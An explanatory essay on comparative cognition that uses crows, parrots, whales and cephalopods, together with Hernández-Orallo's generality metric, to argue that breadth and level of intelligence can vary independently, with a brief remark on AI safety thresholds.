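# What Separately Evolved Animal Intelligences Suggest About General Minds

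## General ability, level of ability, and four groups of animals

Comparative cognition is the branch of psychology that studies how different species perceive, learn, remember and make decisions. Its early researchers worked mostly on primates. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) explains that these researchers wanted to find the evolutionary roots of human intelligence, and the great apes are our close relatives. The field now also covers crows, parrots, dolphins, octopuses and cuttlefish, whose ancestors separated from ours long before the first ape lived. Studying these animals bears on whether a mind could be good at many kinds of problem and yet solve only easy ones.

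Questions about "general intelligence" are hard to ask clearly because the phrase covers both how many kinds of problem a mind can handle and how hard a problem can get before the mind fails. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate these two ideas in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They observe that people have a word for someone who is very capable at a specific set of tasks, "savant", but no ready picture of the reverse, an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing more.

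*Capability*, or level, is how difficult the tasks are that a mind can solve, whatever their spread across kinds. *Generality*, or breadth, is how evenly a mind succeeds across kinds of task up to some level of difficulty. The definition limits difficulty because no animal or machine has unlimited resources, so none could succeed at every task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues require only that a fully general agent cover all tasks up to an equivalent difficulty, where difficulty depends on the resources a task takes. A mind that can solve only easy tasks can therefore be fully general. Both measures require ordering tasks from easy to hard, and both come from a graph of success against difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is higher the more the curve resembles a single steep fall.

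People who repair houses come in all four combinations of breadth and strength. An experienced builder can wire, plumb, plaster and roof, including the difficult jobs in each trade (broad and strong). A handyman changes tap washers, rehangs doors, patches plaster and replaces light switches, but calls someone else when the house needs rewiring (broad but weak). A restorer of medieval stained glass does work that few living people can do, but cannot hang a door (narrow and strong). A helper on their first morning can only sand a plank (narrow and weak). The builder and the handyman may be equally general, since each succeeds evenly across the trades up to some level of difficulty, but that level is higher for the builder.

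Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve finding a missing letter in a series. Two programs that searched for arithmetic progressions scored high on capability because they solved some difficult series of that type. They scored lower on generality than most of the people because they failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

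There is some reason to expect evolution to produce the handyman's pattern. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a species that copes with two undemanding situations should do better than a species that copes only with a third, demanding one. The argument assumes that all three situations are equally common and equally rewarding, which is seldom true in real environments. A bird that lives on one kind of nut gains more from opening that nut than from any amount of versatility, and this kind of pressure favours specialists. Theory alone therefore can't settle the question, and the evidence has to come from actual animals.

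### Separate origins and shared ancestors

Two species with a similar ability may both have inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called shared inheritance, or homology. It is also possible that their common ancestor lacked the ability and each lineage evolved it separately, which is called convergent evolution.

Wings are the textbook example of convergence, but only some of their features evolved separately. Birds and bats both descend from a four-limbed animal that could not fly. A bat flies on a membrane of skin stretched across very long fingers, whereas a bird flies on feathers anchored to its forearm and to the fused bones of its wrist and hand. The two groups evolved flight separately but inherited the forelimb from their common ancestor. Whether wings evolved separately therefore depends on which feature of the wing is meant. The same is true of minds. Two species might inherit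 nerve cells and simple forms of learning from a common ancestor and then separately evolve a good memory for hidden food. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, takes this point to its limit, arguing that because all life has one origin, convergence has in one sense never happened on Earth, though in another sense it is everywhere.

Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, use the term "convergence" more strictly, requiring similar selection pressures. They apply it to crows and apes, which both deal with complicated societies and food supplies, but hesitate to apply it to cuttlefish, which live mostly alone. The wider definition, under which only the ancestor matters, is more useful here because the question is whether breadth can arise without our own ancestry, whatever the selection pressures.

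The oldest split relevant here is between vertebrates and cephalopods, the molluscs that include octopuses, cuttlefish and squid. Pendleton and Clayton date it to more than 550 million years ago, and the split between mammals and the line that led to crows to about 320 million years ago. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, date the latter split to roughly 296 million years ago, but the difference is too small to affect anything that follows.

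Whales and primates are much more closely related to each other. *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007) places their common ancestor more than 95 million years ago, which is near the upper limit of what genetic evidence allows. *The Interrelationships of Placental Mammals and the Limits of Phylogenetic Inference* dates the last common ancestor of all living placental mammals to between 86 and 100 million years ago, and whales and primates cannot have split before that animal lived. Foley (2023) places the splits between the major placental groups in the Cretaceous, which ended 66 million years ago. Whales and primates therefore split between 100 and 66 million years ago.

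The split between crows and parrots is the hardest to put a date on. Stiller, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity of avian evolution revealed by family-level genomes*, compared the genomes of 363 bird species. Most living birds belong to a group called Neoaves, and the study's tree places all but two of the splits within that group after the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. The perching birds, the order that includes crows, had their last common ancestor 50.7 million years ago. Parrots had already split off by then, so the split should fall between about 66 and 51 million years ago. *De Novo Whole-Genome Sequencing and Assembly of the Yellow-Throated Bunting (Emberiza elegans)* gives a direct estimate of 65.4 million years, from a comparison that includes the American crow and the budgerigar, a small parrot. Other studies support older dates. Miller and colleagues' 2019 review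 gives 96.4 million years, and *New fossils imply a deeper origin of modern birds in the Mesozoic* argues that the main burst in which the bird orders formed probably came before the extinction.

These dates mean that the four groups are not equally independent cases. An ability shared by crows and parrots might well go back to their last common ancestor, which is very unlikely for one shared by crows and octopuses. Whales raise a similar doubt. Marino reports that some critics refuse to call the likeness between whales and primates convergence, because both have mammalian brains under shared genetic control. She replies that the two kinds of brain grew large by different routes, with different arrangements of cells, so shared ancestry still allowed considerable divergence.

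### Crows, parrots, whales and octopuses

The crow family, or corvids, includes crows, ravens, rooks, jackdaws and jays. Some species live in pairs and others in large flocks, and most hide food for times when it is scarce. Miller and colleagues' 2019 review collects the behaviour behind corvids' reputation for intelligence. New Caledonian crows, for instance, make tools in the wild, and California scrub-jays keep track of which other birds watched them hide their food.

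Parrots live much as corvids do, though they hoard less. Both groups tend to eat many different foods and have some of the largest brains of any birds for their body size. Some parrots also gather in flocks that keep splitting up and re-forming. African grey parrots can form abstract concepts, Goffin's cockatoos use tools in captivity, and *Core and Shell Song Systems Unique to the Parrot Brain* ranks parrots as the most advanced vocal mimics among non-human animals.

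Whales, dolphins and porpoises (cetaceans) descend from hoofed land mammals that moved into the water about 55 million years ago. Bottlenose dolphins live in large groups with long-lasting bonds, and they form alliances between alliances, which Marino and colleagues describe as rare outside our own species. In laboratories, dolphins have learned to follow the word order of artificial languages and to copy both sounds and movements on request. The evidence is limited in places. *Lateralized cerebellar connectivity differentiates auditory pathways in echolocating and non-echolocating whales* notes that most research concerns only a few of the 94 living species, and *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* warns that laboratory studies of marine mammals often have one or two subjects.

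Octopuses and cuttlefish are the strangest of the four groups. They live short lives, and their nervous system is spread between the head and the arms. They also lack a hippocampus, which mammals depend on to remember events. Cuttlefish can still recall the circumstances in which they learned something. Pendleton and Clayton report that individual cuttlefish waited about 50 to 130 seconds for better prey.

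### Test batteries and associative learning

Feats like these are a poor guide to how broad an animal's intelligence is, because each comes from a test of one skill. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* reports a common criticism of the work on corvids, which is that researchers tested each species on its own speciality, New Caledonian crows on tools and scrub-jays on hidden food. Each success could therefore be a separate adaptation. There is also no test of general aptitude, comparable to a human IQ test, that works across species.

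The usual remedy is a test battery, a fixed set of tasks from several domains that researchers give to the same individuals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalyse results from the Primate Cognition Test Battery for humans, chimpanzees and orangutans. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a broadly similar comparison between ravens and great apes, using problems about objects and about other individuals.

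Designers of test batteries leave out tasks that every animal passes and tasks that every animal fails, because these don't help tell one individual from another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object that this narrows the range of difficulty, adding to the usual problems of small samples and a narrow choice of tasks. The loss is serious for anyone interested in breadth, because failures on easy tasks reveal a specialist (as in the example of the glass restorer and the door), and hard tasks show the limits of an animal's ability.

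A second problem is how to interpret an animal's success. In associative learning, an animal learns which cues and actions are followed by reward, without reasoning about causes. If an action brings food, the animal becomes more likely to repeat it when the same cues return. After enough trials, the result can look like insight. For example, a crow might drop stones into a tube, where their weight tips a platform and releases a nut. The crow may understand that heavy things push platforms down, or it may have learned only that dropping stones there is followed by nuts. It would behave the same way at that tube in either case, so experimenters can distinguish the two explanations only by changing the apparatus or testing the animal before any reward has influenced its behaviour.

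Pendleton and Clayton describe an experiment in which scrub-jays learned that one room always provided breakfast and another never did. During this period the birds had only powdered food, which they could not hide. Then, one evening, they received whole food items without warning. The eight jays hid an average of about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other, although they had already eaten their fill. Past rewards for hiding food in the right room cannot explain this, because there had been none. A determined sceptic could still suggest that the jays had come to link one room with hunger and hid food wherever that link was strongest.

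Such replies are nearly always available. Barton and Barrett (2025) argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that results merely consistent with an animal having some inner representation cannot rule out plausible alternatives, and they blame this for the field's long-running disputes about jays and crows. They add that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated mechanism.

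The two sceptical explanations, however, weaken different claims. If a jay succeeds because of a special adaptation for storing food, its success is little evidence of breadth. If it succeeds through associative learning, the estimate of its level should be lower, but its ability may still be broad, because repeating whatever was rewarded can solve many kinds of simple problem. An animal that relied on this would be a plausible example of a mind that is broad but weak.

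### From animals to other minds

The argument from these animals to minds in general has five steps. The first is to score breadth and level of ability separately, because a single total could be the same for a handyman, who does many jobs fairly well, and a restorer of stained glass, who does one job very well. With these scores, or the closest approximation the data allow, we can examine what each group of animals does, across how many kinds of task, and where it starts to fail.

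If broad ability evolved separately in brains as different as those of a crow and an octopus, it does not require a primate's brain. The claim that it could arise in any kind of mind is much larger, and a handful of animals from one planet may not support it.

The fourth step concerns humans, who can solve problems that no crow can. Our abilities may be broader than a crow's, at a higher level, or both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between general and human-level intelligence applies here.

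The last part of the argument concerns artificial intelligence. If breadth and level of ability can vary independently in animals, engineers might build AI systems that are broad but weak. Developers and regulators set safety thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they require extra precautions. Some people define these thresholds by "human-level" performance, meaning either that a system matches people task by task or that it matches them on some overall score. Such a threshold could miss a system that can do a great many kinds of task but does most of them worse than a person. It could also miss one that far outperforms people at a single dangerous task but fails at simple ones.

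## How to measure breadth separately from level

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that the variance of an individual's results across tasks is a poor measure of breadth. A generalist's results should vary little from task to task, but variance also rises with the level of the scores. An agent that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6 on four tasks has a higher variance than one that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, although its scores are exactly double and no more uneven in proportion. When every task is pass or fail, the variance follows directly from the pass rate, so it adds no information beyond the average score.

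Variance also ignores difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that each solve 15 of 24 items spread over six tasks. Agent A gets something right in every task, while agent B fails two tasks completely, so A has the lower variance and looks broader. But when the items are sorted by difficulty, B looks broader. It solves the easy items reliably and fails as they get harder, whereas A's results are mixed at every difficulty because it always fails one type of item, however easy.

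### The success curve

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore give every task a number *h* on a difficulty scale. Their curve plots ψ(*h*), the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that the agent solves, and the rest follows from it:

- Capability is the area under it: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- M adds up the same successes but counts each in proportion to its difficulty: M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*.
- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
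- Generality is 1/S.

An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a capability equal to that difficulty. Its M is Ψ²/2, the lowest value possible for that capability, so its spread is zero and its generality infinite. If the agent exchanged an easy success for a harder one, its capability would stay the same, but its M would increase, and so would its spread.

Suppose there are ten trades, and the jobs in each are spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. A handyman can do every job up to difficulty 3 in all ten trades, and a builder can do every job up to difficulty 6. A three-trade specialist can do every job in three trades and none in the other seven, which is 30% of the jobs at every difficulty. A six-trade specialist can do 60% of the jobs at every difficulty.

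| Worker | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handyman | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Builder | 6 | 18 | 0 | infinite |
| Three-trade specialist | 3 | 15 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Six-trade specialist | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0.20 |

The handyman is weaker than the six-trade specialist and also more general. Spread here equals the standard deviation of an agent's limits across the ten trades. The three-trade specialist's limit is 10 in three trades and 0 in seven, so its spread is 4.6. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that spread equals a standard deviation when success declines along a normal distribution, but the same arithmetic works for any curve that starts at or below 100% and never rises.

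M is useful in its own right because, if each task takes effort in proportion to its difficulty, M is the total effort behind an agent's abilities. In *I.G*, a working report with an early version of the measure, Hernández-Orallo (2018) imagines a species that already solves everything up to difficulty 10 and has 10.5 more units of effort to use. It could extend its limit to 11 on all tasks, which would raise its capability by 1, or to 17.6 on a tenth of them, which would raise it by only 0.76. The broad improvement is better, provided that all the tasks are equally common.

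Raw generality depends on the units of the scale, so comparing tests requires a normalised version. On a scale from 0 to *q*, an agent's squared spread is 0 at best, Ψ(*q* − Ψ) if its curve is flat, and 2Ψ(*q* − Ψ) if it solves only the hardest tasks. Normalised generality is +1, 0 and −1 in these three cases. The formula as printed subtracts the flat curve's squared spread from the agent's, divides the result by the difference between the worst case and the flat curve, takes the square root and reverses the sign. For any agent better than a flat curve, this requires the square root of a negative number. Taking the root of the ratio's absolute value and restoring the ratio's sign before the final reversal gives the stated range.

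This repair has a side effect, because square roots inflate small fractions. An agent whose squared spread is only 8% below that of a flat curve scores 0.28. Both specialists in the table score 0, not −1, because a negative score requires an agent to do worse on easy tasks than on hard ones.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) recommends the same curve for evaluating language models, but defines spread as dispersion around the average difficulty of the agent's successes. Under this definition, even a perfect step has a nonzero spread. The handyman and the builder each do every job up to their limit, but the handyman gets a generality of 0.67 and the builder gets 0.24, so the builder looks narrower only because they are stronger.

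A more serious limitation is that the curve records averages. An agent that guesses, and is right 30% of the time on every job in every trade, has the same curve as the three-trade specialist. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 version therefore counts a task as solved only if the agent would succeed on it most of the time, say in 70% of attempts. Under that rule, the guessing agent solves nothing. But applying the rule requires repeated attempts at the same task, and an animal learns the task as it repeats it.

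### Tests on people, rats, apes and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ran thirteen analyses with their measure, and the six in the table below include people or other animals. The correlations in the last column would be close to 1 if breadth and level always rose together, and negative if one tended to fall as the other rose.

| Test | Subjects | Source of the difficulty scale | Mean normalised generality | Correlation of generality with capability |
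|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | Complexity of the series | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, six neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of scents to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | Ranking of the orangutans' scores | 0.74 | 0.13 |
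| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference set of scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In the maze test, each person traced routes through 23 lattices and tried to collect as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, the density of dots and the number of steps in the route. The correlation of 0.03 means that how hard a maze people could solve was practically unrelated to how evenly they succeeded below that level. About 13% of people had negative scores, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that they relied on habits, such as staying near the middle, that suit some mazes and not others. This is the best evidence in the set that the two measures can vary independently within one species, because the sample is large and the difficulty scale does not depend on anyone's answers. Its weakness is that the measure works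 best when the easiest tasks are trivial for everyone, but the mazes ranged from about 9 to 19 on the scale, with none near zero.

The letter series used a more principled difficulty scale, Levin's Kt. It adds the length of a program that solves the series to the logarithm of the program's running time, and takes the lowest total across all such programs. Kt uses no information about human psychology, yet people did worse on series with higher Kt. More capable people also tended to be more general. Including the 12 computer programs lowers this correlation slightly, to 0.32. One of them, MagicHaskeller, was not designed for letter series but scored in the middle of the human group on both capability and generality.

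In the object recognition test, the subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't trust the resulting correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality. The range of difficulties was small, and each result was an average over a group, with 1,472 people in one group and five macaques in another. Under these conditions, a more capable group nearly completes the curve, which makes the curve steep and the generality high, so the design may have produced the correlation by itself. The correlation also rests on only eight points. The scores on the least distorted images are more informative, because people and macaques always scored above 60% on them and none of the networks did.

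The rats had to tell a new scent from those they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. Researchers usually score this task by counting a rat's correct choices before its first error, which assumes that memory works perfectly until it is full. The rats' performance curves were nearly flat, declining slightly from early on, which counts against a fixed capacity. But every trial posed the same kind of problem, so the curves are little help in measuring breadth. A low score here means that the number of scents poorly predicts whether a rat will succeed.

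The ape scores can't be compared directly with the rest because they come from a different procedure. Nobody had an independent difficulty scale for these tasks, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues set a series of pass marks on each task and took the height of each mark, relative to other individuals' scores, as its difficulty. An orangutan that clears a high mark on a task has also cleared the lower marks on that task, so its curve has to fall. If its rank on each task were pure chance, the curve would fall in roughly a straight line from 100% to zero, which scores about 0.82. The orangutans' average of 0.74 is therefore no evidence that they are broader than the maze solvers. The weak correlations with capability are more useful, since they at least resemble those from the mazes and the rats.

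Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. But in their results from a benchmark of 140 experiments, simple programs that learn from reward were about as capable as people and more general.

### Spearman's g and the law of diminishing returns

Psychologists have long had a statistic for general intelligence, but it measures something else. In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He looked for a hidden variable that could explain these correlations and found a dominant one, which he called *g*. The g factor is thus a property of a group of individuals taking a set of tests, and it expresses how far those who do well on one test also do well on the rest.

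Psychologists also estimate g scores for individuals, but a g score does not show how evenly a person performs across tasks. Hernández-Orallo describes two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all five, while the other scores 1 on four and 0 on the fifth.

A group whose members are all general will show g, but g can also appear when no member is general. If every member solves everything up to a personal limit, anyone who passes a hard item also passes the easier ones, so scores on different items must correlate positively. Hernández-Orallo calculates an average correlation of about 0.47 between single items when limits and difficulties follow the same normal distribution. Grouping the items at random into longer tests raises the correlation above 0.99. But if one crow in a flock solved a random 20% of problems at every difficulty and another solved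 a random 60%, the second crow would do better on every long test. This would produce a strong g even though neither crow was general. The signs of g that researchers have reported in mice and primates therefore don't show how broad any one animal is. A weak g doesn't show this either. In the maze test, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation between people, yet some of those people were very general.

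Spearman also compared people of normal ability with people of low ability. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the normal group and 0.78 in the low group. He proposed that g matters less as ability rises, which became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If breadth behaved the same way, more capable minds would tend to be narrower, and broad but weak animals would be normal.

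The evidence for the law is mixed. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* cites a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. One component accounted for 43.6% of the variation in seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that a meta-analysis confirmed the tendency, but that only a little over half of its studies directly supported the law. The effect may also come from the testing itself. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test results and found that the pattern appears if illness or low motivation lowers some people's scores more than others'. Hernández-Orallo reports that when experimenters gave harder problems to the abler group, the pattern disappeared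 and the abler group showed the higher correlations.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues restate Spearman's law as a prediction that generality falls as capability rises. Only one of their thirteen analyses, of programs that classify flowers, shows a clear fall. These results are good evidence against a general trade-off between breadth and level within a group, but they do not refute Spearman's claim, which was about correlations between tests.

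### One score for all environments

Computer scientists have tried to define intelligence without any population at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they include every environment that a computer could simulate with a limited total reward. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

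where V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the score with an agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats whichever action has been rewarded best, and otherwise it acts at random. This is almost the simplest form of associative learning. They argue that it should outscore Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can use simple regularities in nearly every environment, whereas Deep Blue only plays chess. They also doubt that people would score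 especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

The score therefore rewards breadth, but it can't replace separate measures of breadth and level. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A handyman and a builder might get nearly the same score. A complex environment can also be very easy, such as the intricate one Legg and Hutter describe that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. It remains useful mainly as a theoretical reference point, as in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses it to treat intelligence as a continuum without precise thresholds.

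The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it, so choosing a machine in effect determines which environments count as simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) emphasise in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score is relative to that choice.

### Dependence on the difficulty scale

The generality measure requires a similar decision about whose failures set the difficulty scale, and that decision can reverse the result. A dog might solve five puzzles that depend on smell and fail five that depend on sight. If the scale reflects how often people fail, the smell puzzles are the five hardest, and the dog's normalised generality is −1. If it reflects how often dogs fail, the smell puzzles are the five easiest, and the same results give a score of +1. A person who solved only the sight puzzles would get the opposite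 scores. A scale based on human difficulty can therefore make another species look as narrow as the measure allows.

Mixing the two kinds of puzzle evenly along the scale doesn't fully solve the problem. If they alternate, the dog scores about +0.45 when the easiest puzzle is a smell puzzle and about −0.45 when it is a sight puzzle. With only ten tasks, swapping neighbours is enough to change an animal's score from fairly general to fairly erratic, and many animal test batteries are not much longer.

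Stretching the difficulty scale can change the measurements even if the tasks stay in the same order. The builder and the six-trade specialist both had a capability of 6. Squaring every difficulty keeps the jobs in order but extends the scale to 100. The builder's capability becomes 36 and the specialist's becomes 60, while the builder is still perfectly general and the specialist still scores 0 for generality. Agents between these extremes change in both capability and generality. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that capability changes under such rescaling and prefers scales whose units add up sensibly, as units of computing effort might.

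Real data from flower-classifying programs show the same dependence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 419 programs that sort 150 irises into three species and analysed the same answers using two difficulty scales. One scale rated a flower as hard if many of its ten closest matches belonged to another species. On that scale, generality fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.32, and the most capable program was a neural network. The other scale counted how many questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. On that scale, the correlation was +0.11, and the most capable program was a simple linear method.

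Scales taken from the task itself, such as the number of scents to remember or the length of a delay, are the same for every species and avoid the circularity of judging dogs by what dogs find easy. But a one-minute delay may be a different problem for an animal that hides food than for one that never does. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a fair comparison of humans with machines requires a shared range of tasks and shared prior knowledge, and the same requirement makes sense between species. Hernández-Orallo lists some partial remedies, such as apparatus that is new to every subject and problems made of abstract, unfamiliar elements.

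His 2018 report proposes plotting octopuses, crows, primates, raccoons and koalas by capability and generality, and predicts that they would land in very different places. The plot would need a difficulty scale that suits all of these animals. Levin's Kt is the nearest candidate, because changing the reference machine shifts its difficulties by no more than a fixed amount. That shift matters more for agents with a low difficulty limit, so the scores of broad but weak minds depend most on the choice of scale.

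## Crows, ravens and parrots

No established difficulty scale covers both birds and apes, so the closest anyone has come to measuring the breadth of a bird's intelligence is to give the same individuals many kinds of task. Simone Pika and colleagues made the broadest attempt with ravens, in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They raised eight ravens by hand and adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery for an animal that chooses by pecking. The birds did nine tasks about objects and six about other individuals at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. One raven stopped taking part during the second round. Pika and colleagues then compared the scores with those of the chimpanzees and orangutans that Herrmann and colleagues had tested for a 2007 study.

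The table shows five groups of tasks, called scales. The last two columns give an ape's odds of choosing correctly as a multiple of a raven's, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model. If a raven is right half the time, an ape with 4.5 times its odds is right about 82% of the time, and an ape with 1.5 times its odds is right 60% of the time.

| Scale | Example of a task | Chimpanzees' relative odds | Orangutans' relative odds |
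|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Finding food under one of three cups after a person rotates the tray or swaps the cups | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Communication | Choosing the cup that a person points to | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Causality | Choosing the cup that rattles when a person shakes it | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger of two piles of food | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Theory of mind | Choosing the cup that a person is trying to open | 1.3 | 1.1 |

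The apes scored higher on all five scales, but only the gap in space is large. Pika and colleagues describe the ravens as similar to the apes in quantities and theory of mind, and slightly below them in causality and communication. The study tested only eight ravens, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. The evidence that the gap varies between scales is also modest. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.059, which the researchers call significant although it is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

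For three more tasks, the score expected from guessing was unknown. These tested whether an animal would follow a person's gaze, draw a person's attention to food, or solve a puzzle after watching a person solve it. Ravens and apes did not differ reliably on these tasks, but both usually failed the puzzles. The model's coefficients imply that a typical raven copied the solution about 2% of the time and a typical ape about 4 to 6%.

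The ravens did no better at 16 months than at four, and Pika and colleagues conclude that their abilities were already fully developed at four months. By contrast, Miller and colleagues' 2026 review found that performance improved with age in 20 of the 33 corvid studies that reported a trend. The ravens' lack of improvement is some evidence against associative learning as an explanation for their performance, because they received food for correct choices in every round. But the rounds were four months apart and most variants of a task had only six trials, so the birds had little opportunity to learn from reward. One experimenter also ran the first two rounds and another ran the last two, so the effect of age is harder to separate from the effect of the experimenter.

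The low scores on space are surprising in a bird that hides meat and raids the stores of others. Ravens have also passed the most advanced tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight, in which an animal has to work out where an object went while it was moving under cover. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have treated the experimenter as a competitor for the food. That should have lowered their scores on quantities too, since the same people handled the food, but quantities was their best scale. A simpler possibility is that ravens are excellent at remembering places but have no practice at following identical cups as they change places, because hidden meat stays where it is until something takes it.

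Human testers are also a handicap on the social tasks. Young ravens begin to follow the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks, but begin to follow a person's gaze only seven weeks later. A raven's score for reading human signals may therefore underestimate its social skills with other ravens.

### Parrots on the same battery

Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, gave the battery to four species of parrot and got a very different result. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, they tested eight African greys and 29 macaws of three species (great green, blue-throated and blue-headed). The birds performed at chance levels, with no difference between physical and social tasks or between species, apart from a few exceptions listed by Pika and colleagues. Three of the species beat chance at finding food that a person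 had moved while it was hidden, and one of them, the blue-throated macaw, also did so when the tray rotated.

Surprisingly, the parrots did significantly worse than primates on only one of the scales. An animal that scores at chance can still match a chimpanzee if the chimpanzee scores only slightly above chance, or if the samples are too small to reveal the difference. Chimpanzees beat the parrots on physical tasks overall. Matching an ape on a task that apes find hard is no great achievement, so the ravens' similarity to apes also calls for some caution.

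A score at chance is ambiguous because a bird may choose at random either because it does not understand the task or because it is not trying. Most tasks in the battery offer two or three choices, so guessing earns food half or a third of the time. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes a memory test in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better with nine containers than with two, probably because careless choices earned them less food. Parrots might also do better with more choices.

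The birds' relationships with their testers also differed. The ravens' two testers had raised them, whereas the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters who had not raised them and four unfamiliar assistants. Age may have mattered as well, because parrots develop more slowly than ravens, and the grey parrots and blue-headed macaws at the same research station were still a year old when they took a later test.

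However, monkeys as well as apes can do the spatial tasks. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, baboons and long-tailed macaques beat chance on all four, so the parrots' failure could be a real weakness, at least at that age. Krasheninnikova and colleagues leave the question open. Parrots' results on other tests are the best reason to doubt that the battery measured their ability accurately.

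### Griffin, kea and cockatoos

The most striking of these results comes from Griffin, a grey parrot who was 20 years old when the experiment began. The experiment builds on a simple task in which an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Infants of 17 months and some individuals of almost every species tested choose the other cup. They may be reasoning that the food is in A or B, that it is not in A, and that it must therefore be in B, which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism. But an animal could also just avoid the empty cup and try the other one, without becoming any more confident that it holds the food.

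A test with four cups can distinguish these explanations. The experimenter hides one reward in A or B and another in C or D, then shows that B is empty. A must then hold a reward, while C and D each have a 50% chance of holding one. A subject that merely avoids B should choose A about a third of the time, and children aged two and a half chose it 36% of the time. Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018) report in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* that Griffin succeeded and outperformed even five-year-olds. Their controls ruled out a learned habit of choosing the cup next to the empty one.

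Griffin knows English labels for objects, colours and shapes but has no words for "or" or "not", so the task does not require words for logical relations. It may not require logic in a strict sense either. Pepperberg and colleagues accept that a subject could succeed by picturing the possible hiding places and judging how likely each is.

Griffin is also good at different kinds of problems. He can predict which object a person is likely to draw from a mixed set about as well as children of six or seven, and his memory for objects that move while hidden is almost identical to that of human adults. This is evidence of breadth within one bird, which is more informative than feats by different birds. But Griffin has lived in a laboratory since he was seven and a half weeks old, so we can't tell from his results what an ordinary grey parrot would do.

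Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested six kea, mountain parrots from New Zealand. Each kea watched a person take one token from each of two jars and hold one in each closed hand, then chose a hand. Some tokens earned food and the rest were duds. In one condition, both jars held 20 food tokens, but one had 100 duds and the other had 4, so the birds couldn't find the better jar by comparing food tokens alone. Four birds chose it more often than chance within 20 trials. In another condition, both jars held 63 duds, but one had 57 food tokens and the other had 3, so the birds couldn't find the better jar by avoiding duds alone, and all six succeeded.

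The researchers next put a barrier halfway down each jar, so that the person could reach only the tokens above it. Five of the six kea took the barrier into account in both versions of the test. In the last experiment, one person repeatedly picked out food tokens from a jar of mostly duds, while another drew blindly from a jar of mostly food tokens. When both then drew from evenly mixed jars, three kea preferred the person who had picked out food tokens.

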